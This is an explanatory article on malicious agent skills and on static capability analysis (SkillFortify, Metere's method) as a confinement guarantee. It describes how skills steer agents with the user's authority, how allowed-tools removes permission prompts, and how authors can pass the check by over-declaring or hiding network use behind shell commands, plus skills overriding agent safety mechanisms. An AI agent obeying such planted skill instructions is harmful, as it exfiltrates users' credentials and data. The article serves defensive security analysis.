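# Data exfiltration, privilege escalation and use of undeclared resources by malicious agent skills

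## What an agent skill is and whose authority it uses

An agent skill is a directory of instructions, and often scripts, that an AI agent uses to do a particular job, such as filling in PDF forms or deploying a website. The agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run shell commands and fetch web pages for the person using it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that several dozen products have since adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. Anyone can write a skill, and public marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of them.

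When a person installs a skill, a stranger's files can act with that person's access. One proposed safeguard is a confinement guarantee, a promise that everything the skill does stays within its declared capabilities. These are the kinds of resource its author says it needs and the level of access to each. Static capability analysis is one way to provide this guarantee. An analyst works out what the skill can do from its files, without running it, and compares the result with the declaration. The aim is to rule out skills that send out private data, gain authority or use resources their authors didn't declare. Whether the guarantee can do this depends first on where a skill's authority comes from.

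### From directory to running program

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with frontmatter, a short header of labelled fields that must contain the skill's name and a description of what it does and when to use it. The author may add a licence, a free-text note on compatibility, arbitrary metadata, and a list called allowed-tools. The body follows the header and sets out the procedure for the agent in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on format. The skill's directory may also hold executable scripts, further documentation, assets such as templates and lookup tables, and any other files.

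Installing a skill means copying this directory to a place where the agent looks for skills. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, a study of 6,309 marketplace listings, point out that the user approves nothing beyond the copy itself. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can copy a skill without deliberately choosing to. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a skill in the user's home directory loads in every project on the machine, while a skill in a code repository loads for everyone who works in that repository. Someone who clones a colleague's repository therefore gets its skills along with its code.

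The agent loads a skill in stages to save room in the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once). At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about a hundred tokens per skill. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole body of SKILL.md, and it opens the remaining files only if the task needs them. The model decides whether a request matches by interpreting the description, which the skill's author wrote. As Li and colleagues note, this gives the author considerable influence over when the skill is used.

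The text of a skill's body becomes instructions when the model reads it, because the model receives it in the same stream as everything else it is working from and acts on it. In Claude Code, the body enters the conversation as a single message and stays there, so a sentence in it can affect work that the user requests several turns later. When the body calls for a bundled script, the agent starts the script through the shell, and it runs like any other program on the machine. The script's output enters the context window but its source code does not, so in the ordinary case, Li and colleagues write, the agent "sees a result without seeing what produced it". An agent could read the file first, but nothing in the loading process makes it do so.

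In Claude Code, a skill's author can also mark a line of SKILL.md as a command. Claude Code runs the command and replaces it with its output before the model receives the text, so the model cannot stop the command from running.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

None of these steps creates a new operating-system privilege. If a developer's agent runs under her own account, it can already read her files, run shell commands, reach the internet and use any credentials she keeps where it can find them. Installing a skill leaves those abilities the same but changes who directs the agent. Pandey and colleagues describe what a skill gains as "the standing to direct the agent, not new privilege".

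A skill's authority depends on what the agent's session can do. Li and colleagues write *A* for the set of all actions open to the agent (file operations, network calls, new processes) and *D* for the actions a skill declares. The standard does not require agents to restrict a skill to *D*, so every installed skill can in principle also use the undeclared actions, *A* ∖ *D*. The size of *A* varies by product. The same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, where the user can turn on file and network isolation. Half the listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample contained evidence that the skill could use a shell, and an unconfined shell on a developer's machine allows nearly every action in *A*. Their figure comes from an AI model's reading of the files, so it measures potential rather than actual use.

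This kind of access is called ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their example is Unix file permissions. To open a file, a program gives the operating system the file's name and presents no credential. The request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. An agent session works the same way. A command runs with the user's access whether the user's request or a paragraph in a skill prompted it, and the operating system cannot distinguish between them.

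*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the resulting problem and illustrated it with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept its own file in SYSX, where it recorded statistics about which language features people used, so Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing information was lost.

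The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, and no component malfunctioned when it used that permission for a purpose nobody at Tymshare had intended. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the person who ran it and the company that had licensed it, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. Screening file names would not have solved this, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people had legitimate reasons to send output there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

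Hardy's preferred remedy was to combine the name of a file with the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a single reference that both identified the output file and authorised writing to it. A user without access to the billing file would have no such reference to it. Hardy called the reference a capability. In work on agent skills, the word usually means only a description of what a skill may do, which does not by itself restrict the skill's access.

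An agent running a skill is in much the same position as the compiler. The user supplies the authority by running the session, and the skill's author supplies the target by writing which file to open or where to send a report. The agent then uses the user's authority to act on that target. The agent is arguably easier to confuse than the compiler was, because the compiler took only a file name from its user, while a skill's author can write instructions about anything the agent can do.

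The confused deputy parallel fits a skill's instructions better than its scripts. A malicious script is not a confused deputy, because it does what its author intended and, once the agent starts it, has the user's authority itself. Hardy mentions this case in passing as the "companion problem", the Trojan horse. The difference matters for analysis because an analyst can at least try to enumerate a script's operations, while an instruction takes effect only through a model's interpretation of it.

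### The allowed-tools field

In the Agent Skills specification, as it stood in October 2026, the allowed-tools field is an optional list of tools "pre-approved to run". Agents commonly ask the user to confirm a consequential action, and pre-approval removes that step. The field therefore does more to loosen control over a skill than to restrict it, which may surprise readers used to the permission screens on a phone. It is labeled "experimental", with a warning that support may vary between agents.

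According to Anthropic, when a skill is invoked in Claude Code, the agent can use the tools the skill lists without asking the user. This permission ends when the user sends their next message, although the skill's text stays in the conversation. The agent can also call tools the skill doesn't list, subject to the user's existing permission settings. For example, if a skill for tidying spreadsheets lists only a file-reading tool, the agent can still run shell commands while following it, and the user's settings determine whether a prompt appears first. If the skill's author adds the shell to the list, the agent can run those commands without a prompt, unless the user has a rule that specifically requires one or forbids the command.

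The allowed-tools list also affects commands that run before the model reads a skill. Outside its automatic mode, Claude Code abandons the skill if such a command lacks permission, but an entry in the list can supply that permission. The skill's author, who writes the list, thus benefits from making it broad. Anthropic warns that a skill "can grant itself broad tool access" and advises users to review the list in any repository before running Claude Code there. Claude Code applies the list for repository skills even in a non-interactive run in a folder that the user has never marked as trusted.

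Other settings do restrict tools. A user can write rules that deny a tool, and an organisation can make Claude Code ignore allowed-tools in personal and project skills. Claude Code also has a field called disallowed-tools, outside the common standard, which removes tools while a skill is active. The skill's author sets this field too, so it offers no protection against a malicious author. In applications built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers, allowed-tools has no effect, according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills in the SDK*. Li and colleagues conclude that neither a user deciding whether to install a skill nor a tool auditing it can rely on a declaration that one agent applies and another discards.

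Even if every agent enforced the field, it would be a poor declaration of the resources a skill uses, because it names tools, and a single tool such as a shell can reach files, the network and stored credentials. Few skill authors use the field. Pandey and colleagues found entries in 770 of the 6,061 listings whose headers they could parse.

Li and colleagues say that an agent follows a skill's instructions without asking the user to confirm each action. That is too strong for Claude Code, which still prompts the user before using tools outside the skill's list of allowed tools if the user's settings require it. These prompts are a coarse check, though, because a user who agrees to run a script agrees to everything in it, including file reads and network connections that the prompts don't show.

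### The attacker and the three threats

The attacker who matters most here is the malicious author, who writes and publishes the skill and controls every file in it, including the declaration. The author can therefore declare very little and ship code that can do much more. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) includes this attacker in its threat model, along with someone who takes over a marketplace, someone who poisons a component that the skill depends on, and an insider. Malicious authors were behind ClawHavoc, a campaign of credential-stealing skills in early 2026. In the similar model that Li and colleagues use, the attacker can publish under any identity but cannot alter the language model, break cryptography or force anyone to install a skill, and has no access to the user's machine except what an installed skill obtains.

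A skill is unchecked if no person or automated analyser compares its files with its declaration before the agent loads it, and nothing restricts it to that declaration when it runs. This is common. In early 2026, Bhardwaj described the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, where authors could publish skills without formal review, a signature or a declaration of capabilities. At the time, installed skills ran with the agent's full privileges. Li and colleagues found that the major community marketplaces do not require a security review. The Agent Skills standard has a validator, but it only checks that the header is well formed and follows the naming rules, so a skill that steals credentials would pass if its header met those requirements.

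Data exfiltration means sending private data, such as passwords, API keys or conversation history, to a destination the attacker controls. Privilege escalation means gaining authority beyond a limit that should have held, either the skill's declaration or the boundary of the session it runs in. Use of undeclared resources means using a kind of resource, or a level of access, that the skill's declaration leaves out. The three categories overlap. Bhardwaj defines escalation relative to the declared capabilities, so a skill that opens an undeclared network connection could count as both escalation and undeclared use, and also as exfiltration if private data leaves over that connection.

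Malicious skills are already in circulation. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 5 February 2026) describes an automated scan of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk. The team checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, just under 2% of the total, including credential theft, backdoors and data exfiltration. The figure counts listings, so copies republished under new names count separately, and one party had generated more than forty skills on the same pattern. The true number of malicious listings is probably higher, because the team did not have time to review everything the scanners flagged. Eight of the 76 were still available to install when the report came out. Two of those eight took no malicious action in the usual sense, but inserted hidden characters into the agent's messages and tried to override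 its safety mechanisms.

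## What the confinement guarantee says

Many scanners for agent skills search for known signs of malice, so a clean result means only that the scanner found none. Bhardwaj quotes Cisco's documentation for its own scanner: "no findings does not mean no risk". SkillFortify, the open-source tool that accompanies Bhardwaj's paper, also searches for known signs, but it adds a static capability analysis. Bhardwaj argues that if this analysis finds no undeclared capabilities, the skill provably cannot exceed the capabilities it declares.

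### Capability profiles

SkillFortify describes every skill in terms of eight types of resource: the filesystem, the network, environment variables, the shell, other skills it can invoke, the clipboard, the browser and databases. Environment variables are named values that a program inherits from its session, and they often include passwords and API keys. Bhardwaj drew the list from two earlier studies, one of 42,447 skills and one of 7,027 malicious tools that researchers generated with a language model.

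A skill has one of four levels of access to each resource:

NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN

The symbol ⊑ means "is no higher than". READ lets a skill observe a resource, WRITE lets it observe and change the resource, and ADMIN also lets it grant or revoke access for others. A capability is a pair such as (filesystem, READ).

A full profile assigns one of four levels to each of the eight resources, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible profiles. One profile lies within another if its level for every resource is no higher than the other's. In many pairs, neither profile lies within the other. For example, a skill that can only read files and a skill that can only read from the network each have access that the other lacks.

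Mathematicians call this structure a lattice. Any two profiles have a smallest profile that contains them both, formed by taking the higher of the two levels for each resource. The bottom profile has NONE for every resource, and the top profile has ADMIN for every resource. One of the paper's proofs gives the lattice's "height" as 65,536, but that is the number of profiles. The height is the length of the longest upward path from bottom to top, which is 24 steps because each of the eight levels can rise three times. The error doesn't affect the proof, which only requires the height to be finite.

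Profiles do not record file names, web addresses or the purpose of an action, so a skill that opens one folder of invoices has the same filesystem level as a skill that opens the user's private keys. The ordering also treats the eight resources as independent, so WRITE access to the shell does not include any access to the network, although a shell command can open a network connection.

### The violation check

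Write *D*(*r*) for the level of access to resource *r* that a skill declares, and *I*(*r*) for the level that the analyser infers from its files. The skill passes if *I* ⊑ *D*, meaning that the inferred profile lies within the declared one. Otherwise SkillFortify reports the resources for which the inferred level is too high:

Viol = { *r* : *I*(*r*) ⋢ *D*(*r*) }

For example, a skill might total invoices in one currency by reading them from a folder and looking up exchange rates on a website. Its author declares READ access to the filesystem and READ access to the network. The analyser reads the skill's files and infers READ access to the filesystem, READ access to environment variables and WRITE access to the network.

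| Resource | Declared | Inferred | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | READ | READ | within the declaration |
| Network | READ | WRITE | violation |
| Environment | NONE | READ | violation |
| The other five | NONE | NONE | within the declaration |

The violation set is therefore {network, environment}, but this doesn't show whether the author is malicious. The exchange-rate service might need an API key, which the script reads from an environment variable, and might accept queries only through web requests that submit data. An honest author could easily forget to declare either kind of access. A script that sent every password in the environment to a stranger's server would produce the same two violations.

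The skill's author can clear the violations by changing the code, raising the declaration or leaving the declaration out. SkillFortify makes the comparison only "if the skill declares" a set of capabilities, and the Agent Skills standard has no field for one, though a sample skill in Bhardwaj's paper puts its capabilities in an extra header field. A cautious installer could treat a missing declaration as NONE for every resource, but almost any useful skill would then fail.

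### The three theorems

Bhardwaj's Theorem 4.9, on the soundness of the analysis, concerns what a skill does when it runs. Suppose the check finds no violations. Then whenever the skill accesses a resource *r* at some level *ℓ*, in any execution,

*ℓ* ⊑ *D*(*r*).

The proof combines two inequalities. The inferred level is at least as high as any level *ℓ* the skill actually uses, so *ℓ* ⊑ *I*(*r*). A clean check means *I*(*r*) ⊑ *D*(*r*). Together they give *ℓ* ⊑ *I*(*r*) ⊑ *D*(*r*).

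Checking that *I*(*r*) ⊑ *D*(*r*) takes only eight comparisons. Establishing that *ℓ* ⊑ *I*(*r*) is harder, because it requires an analyser that never misses an access. Bhardwaj concedes that SkillFortify achieves this only for the operations it extracts from a skill's files. If a script assembles a command from fragments as it runs, or reads a web address from another file, the tool does not extract the resulting operation. Bhardwaj calls such an operation "outside the theorem, not a counterexample to it". But the theorem as worded covers every access in every execution, so a skill that reached the network in this way without declaring it would be a counterexample. To hold for the tool, the theorem needs the further condition that the skill performs only the operations the tool has extracted.

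Theorem 5.6, on static confinement, is about a skill's code rather than its executions. Each operation *o* in the code needs a certain level of access to a certain resource. Reading a file needs READ access to the filesystem, for example, and running a command needs WRITE access to the shell. If the check finds no violations, then every operation that the code can reach satisfies

level(*o*) ⊑ *D*(resource(*o*)).

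The proof covers each way of building a program from smaller pieces. The analyser counts the operations in both pieces of a sequence and in both branches of a conditional, although only one branch will run. It counts the body of a loop once, because repeating an operation does not raise the level of access it needs. If the skill calls a function of its own, the analyser counts the operations inside that function. The inferred level for a resource is defined as the highest level that any of these operations needs, so no operation can exceed it. If the check passes, the inferred level is within what the skill declared.

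This argument is hard to fault, but it adds little to the definition of an inferred level. As Bhardwaj notes, it has the advantage of not relying on any protection while the skill runs. But it covers only operations present in the code, so it leaves out anything in a program that the skill downloads later.

Theorem 5.7, on runtime confinement, makes no use of inferred capabilities. It concerns a sandbox, an environment that stands between a skill and the machine and examines each action before allowing it. A skill in this sandbox has no ambient authority and cannot forge capabilities. The sandbox refuses any action *a* unless

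level(*a*) ⊑ *D*(resource(*a*)).

The sandbox described in Theorem 5.7 would check each action rather than the text that led to it, so it would also cover commands that a script assembles at run time. The first version of SkillFortify does not include this sandbox. Bhardwaj calls the theorem a "design theorem", meaning a specification for a sandbox yet to be built.

### What a passing skill cannot do

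Bhardwaj concludes that a skill passing the static check is "provably confined in the abstract domain", and so cannot "exfiltrate data", "escalate privileges" or "abuse undeclared resources".

The guarantee is stated "in the abstract domain", which is the set of 65,536 profiles that the analyser uses in place of the real contents of memory, files and network connections. This domain represents a skill only as a list of eight levels. The inequality *ℓ* ⊑ *D*(*r*) rules out the use of undeclared resources of the eight types, and escalation in the paper's sense, which is access beyond the declaration. But it does not restrict which data a skill reads or where it sends them within its declared access, so the theorems exclude exfiltration only when it requires access missing from the declaration.

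Later, when discussing limitations, Bhardwaj describes Theorem 4.9 more cautiously, as "a statement about capability confinement, not about malware detection". For instance, a skill can stay within its declaration but still deceive people into installing it by imitating a popular skill's name.

### The attacker model

The claim about the three threats also assumes an attacker model called DY-Skill, named after the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, studied the exchange of encrypted messages over a network. Public-key encryption usually withstands someone who only listens, but a badly designed protocol may fail against an "active saboteur" who impersonates a user or alters a message. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes the Dolev-Yao model, in which every message between honest parties passes through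 an adversary who can read, alter or redirect it. The adversary can decrypt a message only with the right keys, so an analyst can concentrate on flaws in the protocol rather than in the encryption.

Bhardwaj's adaptation replaces the network with the supply chain for skills, and messages with skill packages. A package consists of a name, a version, the skill's contents and its declared capabilities. As in the original model, the attacker can intercept packages, inject new ones, modify them in transit or stop them from arriving. Bhardwaj also allows the attacker to forge skills with any contents and any declaration, and to alter a marketplace's entries, but not to forge a signature without the key.

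In Theorem 3.6, Bhardwaj proves that this attacker is "maximal", meaning that it can reproduce the effects of any other attacker on the supply chain. He sorts the things an attacker might do into kinds and matches each kind to one of the six powers, so the theorem covers only the kinds of action he lists.

Just as Dolev and Yao assumed that encryption is unbreakable, Bhardwaj assumes that a skill running in a correctly built sandbox cannot reach a resource outside the capabilities the sandbox gives it. Bhardwaj's assumption is bigger because Dolev and Yao were idealising ciphers that already existed, whereas SkillFortify has no sandbox to idealise. The assumption is also very close to the conclusion of Theorem 5.7, so it cannot independently support the theorem.

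The two static theorems don't depend on a perfect sandbox or on the attacker model. Their proofs apply to any skill with a declaration, whoever wrote it, and don't use the model's six powers. The model is still useful because it makes explicit that the attacker writes the declaration.

### Who sets the limit

A malicious author can declare ADMIN access to all eight resources. No level is higher than ADMIN, so *I*(*r*) ⊑ *D*(*r*) for every resource, whatever the analyser infers. The violation set is therefore always empty, and the skill passes. Theorem 4.9 then guarantees only that the skill will not exceed ADMIN, which is true of every program. The skill could send the user's private keys to its author and still count as confined. Even a perfect sandbox would not help, because it would enforce the same declaration and so permit everything.

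It follows from the paper's definitions that a skill that declares ADMIN for everything always passes, though Bhardwaj does not discuss this case. A skill that declares WRITE for everything also always passes, because none of the paper's inference rules assigns a level above WRITE.

A more careful attacker would request less access. For the invoice skill, any declaration passes if it includes at least READ access to the filesystem and the environment and at least WRITE access to the network. That leaves three choices for the filesystem, three for the environment, two for the network and four for each of the other five resources, or 3 × 3 × 2 × 4⁵ = 18,432 declarations, more than a quarter of all those possible. The least conspicuous is the inferred profile itself, which lists exactly the access the code uses.

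The check has some value against such an author because it penalises understatement. A declaration that passes is therefore a fairly reliable upper bound on what the skill's visible code can do, but this protects only people who read the declaration and are willing to reject the skill. A broad declaration may not arouse suspicion, because shell access was common in Pandey and colleagues' sample.

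The capability systems Bhardwaj builds on do not have this problem, because they do not let a program set its own limit. The idea goes back to Dennis and Van Horn (1965), whose conference paper *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* appeared in a journal in 1966. They were designing for computers that ran several people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, in the sense that Hardy later used, for objects such as segments of memory.

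One of their examples was a debugging system, which needs access to its user's files. The program it is testing may be faulty and should not be able to damage those files. The debugging system therefore creates an "inferior sphere" for the program and grants it capabilities, optionally with reduced access. It can grant only capabilities on its own list. If the program tries to use a capability missing from the program's list, the computer suspends the process and returns control to the debugging system.

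Bhardwaj cites Dennis and Van Horn as the basis for the runtime design, but changes who decides which capabilities a program gets. In Bhardwaj's design, a skill starts with whatever capabilities it has declared, as if the program under test in Dennis and Van Horn had filled in its own capability list.

Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), also put the decision outside the untrusted code. They wanted to stop third-party applications on the same web page from interfering with one another or performing actions that the hosting environment forbids. They proved that this is possible in any programming language with two properties. First, a component can affect another's authority only if the other's authority can affect its own. Second, a component cannot give another more authority than it has itself, except for access to newly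 created resources. This second property is called "no authority amplification". In such a language, it is enough to check what the components can do at the start. If none can perform a forbidden action or write anything that a later component can read, running them will not break the isolation.

Maffeis and colleagues found ways to escape from the restricted forms of JavaScript that Facebook and Yahoo used to contain applications and advertisements. They proved their own results for other subsets of ECMAScript 3, the version of JavaScript then current. Bhardwaj relies on their work for Theorem 5.7 but wrongly describes the language as JavaScript's strict mode. More importantly, a skill's scripts ordinarily run with ambient authority, so the result applies to them only if they run in an environment that removes that authority.

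Bhardwaj lets the installer limit skills' capabilities in a separate part of SkillFortify called the dependency resolver. The resolver selects versions of skills to install so that each skill has the others it depends on and none of them conflict. It treats the selection as a logic problem, with a variable *x* for each version of each skill that is true if the installation includes that version. Clause C5 of the problem uses a set of allowed capabilities *P*, where *P*(*r*) is the highest level of access to resource *r* that the installer allows. If a version's capabilities do not lie within *P*, the clause makes its variable false, and the resolver cannot select it.

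The paper is inconsistent about which capabilities C5 examines. One definition describes them as those a version "requires at runtime", and another as its "declared runtime permissions". If they are the declared capabilities, C5 needs the violation check as well, because an author could otherwise get past it by declaring too little. With both in place, and for the operations that the analyser extracts, the guarantee becomes

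*ℓ* ⊑ *I*(*r*) ⊑ *D*(*r*) ⊑ *P*(*r*).

If C5 instead compares the inferred capabilities *I* directly with *P*, the installer's protection does not depend on the declaration.

Suppose the installer of the invoice skill allows READ access to the filesystem and the network and nothing else. The author might try three declarations:

| Declaration | Violation check (*I* ⊑ *D*) | Installer's limit (*D* ⊑ *P*) |
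|---|---|---|
| Filesystem READ, network READ | fails on network and environment | passes |
| Filesystem READ, environment READ, network WRITE | passes | fails on network and environment |
| ADMIN for all eight | passes | fails on all eight |

No other declaration would pass both tests, because a passing declaration would have to contain the inferred profile and fit within the allowed one, and the inferred profile already exceeds what the installer allows. The author can get this skill installed only by changing the code.

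This protection depends on which part of SkillFortify the user runs. The resolver, which requires an optional software package, runs when the user generates a lockfile (a record of the exact versions to install). The command for verifying a single skill compares the inferred capabilities only with the author's declaration.

C5 also applies one allowed set to the whole installation. If the user of the invoice skill also needs a skill that deploys websites through the shell, *P* must include WRITE access to the shell, and the invoice skill can then declare that access and pass. Bhardwaj's clause could easily allow a separate limit for each skill, but someone would then have to decide how much access each skill should have. That depends on the skill's purpose, which the analyser cannot judge from the profile.

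## How static analysis infers what a skill can do

The static part of the confinement guarantee depends on the inferred profile *I*. If the analyser misses a network connection, comparing *I* with the author's declaration will not reveal it.

### From text to capabilities

To build the inferred profile, Bhardwaj's SkillFortify first extracts the items it can recognise from a skill's files: shell commands, web addresses, references to environment variables and blocks of code. It then applies a rule to each item to infer the minimum level of access that a skill containing it should need. Finally, it takes the highest level found for each resource. A resource that triggers no rule stays at NONE.

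| Item in the skill's files | Inferred access |
|---|---|
| Web address | network READ |
| Web request method that submits, changes or deletes data | network WRITE |
| Shell command | shell WRITE |
| Reference to an environment variable | environment READ |
| Keyword for reading a file | filesystem READ |
| Keyword for writing a file | filesystem WRITE |
| Call to another skill | skill invocation WRITE |
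| Database keyword | database READ or WRITE |

These rules produce the inferred profile of the invoice skill. Its file operations imply READ access to the filesystem, and the environment variable that holds its API key implies READ access to the environment. For the network, the address of the exchange-rate service implies READ and the script's submission of data to that service implies WRITE, so the inferred level is their join, WRITE.

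The table covers six of the eight resource types. For the other two, the clipboard and the browser, Bhardwaj's appendix states only that keywords map to READ or WRITE depending on the operation. It doesn't list the keywords, so readers cannot check those two rules.

The analyser applies its rules to the skill's text, whether or not the skill acts on that text. If SKILL.md links to an online manual, the analyser infers READ access to the network even if the skill never opens a connection. A harmless skill that declares no network access would then fail the check. This error is a nuisance, but it doesn't threaten the guarantee, because the inferred level is too high rather than too low.

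### Abstract interpretation

Bhardwaj presents the rules as a case of abstract interpretation, a technique that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. A program may behave differently for every possible input, and nobody can test them all. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, explains that abstract interpretation instead runs the program on summaries of values, such as a range in place of a number or a pattern in place of a set of web addresses.

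Suppose a script multiplies an invoice amount by an exchange rate. The analyser has only a range for each number, 1 to 100 for the amount and 0.5 to 2 for the rate, so it calculates that the product lies between 0.5 and 200. This range contains every result the script could produce, so the analysis is sound. It may also contain results that never occur, perhaps because large invoices only come in one currency. Abstract interpretation gives up some precision in order to cover every input.

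SkillFortify's summary of a program is its profile of eight levels. Two functions connect profiles to what programs actually do. The first, α, takes a set *S* of possible program states and returns the lowest profile that covers all the access in them. The second, γ, takes a profile *a* and returns every state whose access stays within it. They must satisfy

α(*S*) ⊑ *a* if and only if *S* ⊆ γ(*a*).

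In words, the summary of a set of states lies within a profile exactly when that profile permits every state in the set. Mathematicians call a pair of functions with this property a Galois connection. It lets an analyst prove something about profiles and apply the conclusion to real programs, provided each rule for updating a profile covers everything the corresponding piece of the program can do.

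Loops are usually the hard part, because a program may repeat one any number of times. The analyser applies the loop's effect to its summary repeatedly until the summary reaches a fixpoint, meaning it stops changing. A summary that tracks number ranges may never reach one. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 has the range 0 to 1 after one pass, 0 to 2 after two, and so on. Analysers therefore use a shortcut called widening, which jumps to a broader summary such as "0 or more".

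SkillFortify needs neither repetition nor widening. Let *a* be the profile before a loop, and let *b* be the join of the levels that the rules assign to items inside it. After one pass the profile is *a* ⊔ *b*, where ⊔ stands for the join. After a second pass it is

(*a* ⊔ *b*) ⊔ *b* = *a* ⊔ *b*,

because taking the higher of two levels a second time changes nothing. The argument works because *b* is the same on every pass. Each rule considers only whether an item is present, and no rule ever lowers a level. SkillFortify can therefore visit each extracted item once, in any order, without working out the sequence in which the program's instructions run.

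An analyser that ignores the values of variables is simpler, but it cannot follow a command that a loop builds piece by piece.

### Where soundness ends

For each rule, Bhardwaj's proof assumes that the rule has matched something in the skill's files. If the files contain a web address, for example, Bhardwaj argues that fetching it requires at most READ access to the network, which is the level the rule assigns. But soundness also requires that whenever a running skill reaches the network, something in its files must have triggered a network rule. The proof doesn't establish this, so the guarantee doesn't cover any operation that the tool fails to extract, such as a command assembled at run time.

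Benign programs often contain operations that the tool would not extract. The invoice script might read the address of the exchange-rate service from a settings file, so that users can switch to another service. It might also call a third-party library that opens the connection itself. Bhardwaj's proof of static confinement covers calls to built-in operations and to functions whose code is part of the skill, but not calls to functions from separately installed libraries.

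Scripts in separate files may be another gap. Bhardwaj describes how SkillFortify reads code embedded in the instruction file of Claude Code and OpenClaw skills, but doesn't mention separate script files. If the tool doesn't open those files, its guarantee doesn't apply to anything in them.

Some rules also assign too low a level to items that the tool does extract. A script that changes an environment variable has WRITE access to the environment under Bhardwaj's definitions, but the only environment rule assigns READ. Letting other users open a private file counts as ADMIN access, but the filesystem rules assign WRITE at most. In both cases, a skill could declare the lower level, exceed it and still pass. Adding rules could fix this.

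The shell is a more serious problem. Bhardwaj acknowledges in the proof that a skill with shell access "may execute arbitrary shell commands", but the rule raises only the shell's access level. Suppose a skill starts a backup program that the user has already configured to copy a folder to a remote server. The command contains no web address, so the analyser infers WRITE access to the shell and no access to the network. A skill that declares exactly that access passes the check, even though running it sends data over the network.

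The command in this example is plainly visible, and the tool extracts it, but the tool leaves out everything the backup program does after it starts. The theorem holds only if those actions don't count as the skill's, even though the skill caused them. That would probably not reassure a user who relied on the declaration.

### A stricter rule and its cost

Metere's static method, called Method A, treats unknown code as capable of anything. It describes a script by the effects it might have, each combining a capability with a summary of its target, such as network access to hosts in one domain or permission to read files in one folder. Bhardwaj's profile is less detailed because it records no targets. Method A then compares the script's possible effects with those the skill declares.

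Code that the analyser cannot summarise is assigned the set of all effects, written ⊤ ("top"). Metere assigns ⊤ to a whole script if it contains even one reachable use of reflection, where a program runs data as code or otherwise chooses its own operations while running. If the script starts a second program, that program also gets ⊤ unless it is part of the skill and the analyser has examined it too.

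Under this rule, the skill that starts a backup program would fail unless it declared every possible effect. Metere's soundness theorem states that if the declaration covers the analyser's estimate for every script, it also covers every effect the scripts have in any execution. The theorem applies only to scripts, not to the actions a model takes after reading the skill's prose.

Many useful skills fail under this rule. Their authors must remove the constructs that produce ⊤ or give up the highest of the four verification levels in Metere's scheme. Metere argues that reflection is rare in well-curated skills, and that authors shouldn't seek the highest level for a skill whose purpose is to run arbitrary code. This is reasonable for reflection but less convincing for starting other programs, which is much of what skills are for. A skill that calls an installed PDF converter or version-control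 tool would get ⊤ unless someone supplied a trusted description of that tool. Shell access is common among published skills, so the rule could affect many of them.

In Metere's worked example, a skill that fetches and summarises web pages had declared access to one web domain and permission to read from a cache folder. The analysis found that its script also wrote to the cache. Nothing suggests that the skill's author was hiding this. The person responsible for the skill could declare the write access or change the script.

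That example uses Semgrep, an existing code-analysis tool, with a table describing what standard library functions do. Metere's released implementation is simpler. It searches Python, shell and JavaScript or TypeScript code for text patterns, and needs no external tool to trace how values move through a program. It assigns ⊤ when it finds common forms of reflection. In describing the released code, Metere doesn't mention it doing the same for programs that a script starts.

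Metere calls the implementation's verdicts "conservative by construction", but this can be true only of constructs that its patterns match. The soundness theorem assumes an analyser that accounts for what an operation does, whereas the released scanner matches text patterns against how the operation is written. Like SkillFortify, it therefore misses the effects of any operation that matches no pattern. Metere presents Semgrep and similar tools as possible replacements for the scanner.

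### Why no analyser is exact

Better engineering could reduce both missed operations and false alarms, but no analyser can eliminate both for every program. This limit follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually finishes.

No analyser can always determine correctly whether a program will ever use the network. Suppose one could. Take any program *P* that doesn't use the network, and add an instruction at the end that opens a connection. The new program uses the network only if *P* finishes, so the analyser would reveal whether *P* finishes. Turing showed that this is impossible to determine for every such *P*.

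Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have. Metere writes that checking programs for violations is "in general undecidable" when there is no limit on the length of an execution. Elsewhere, Metere describes the set of effects a script can have as "finite, computable". For mainstream programming languages, that can be true of an overestimate of that set, but not of the exact set.

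An analyser that always produces an answer must therefore miss some violations, raise some false alarms or do both. An analyser could achieve soundness, meaning that it never misses an access, by assigning ADMIN access to all eight resources for every skill without reading any files. It would be useless, because only skills that declared all of that access would pass. Metere's rules assign the same broad access, but only for code that is hard to analyse.

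The theorem doesn't prevent exact answers about particular programs or restricted languages. If skills could use only a small language without reflection, shell access or external libraries, an analyser could list every operation in their code. It might still overestimate what a skill can do, because some of those operations might never run, but it needn't miss any.

### Confinement and malware detection

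A confinement check compares a skill with its declaration, while a malware detector is meant to separate harmful skills from harmless ones. Bhardwaj's detection experiments measure only how well SkillFortify works as a malware detector.

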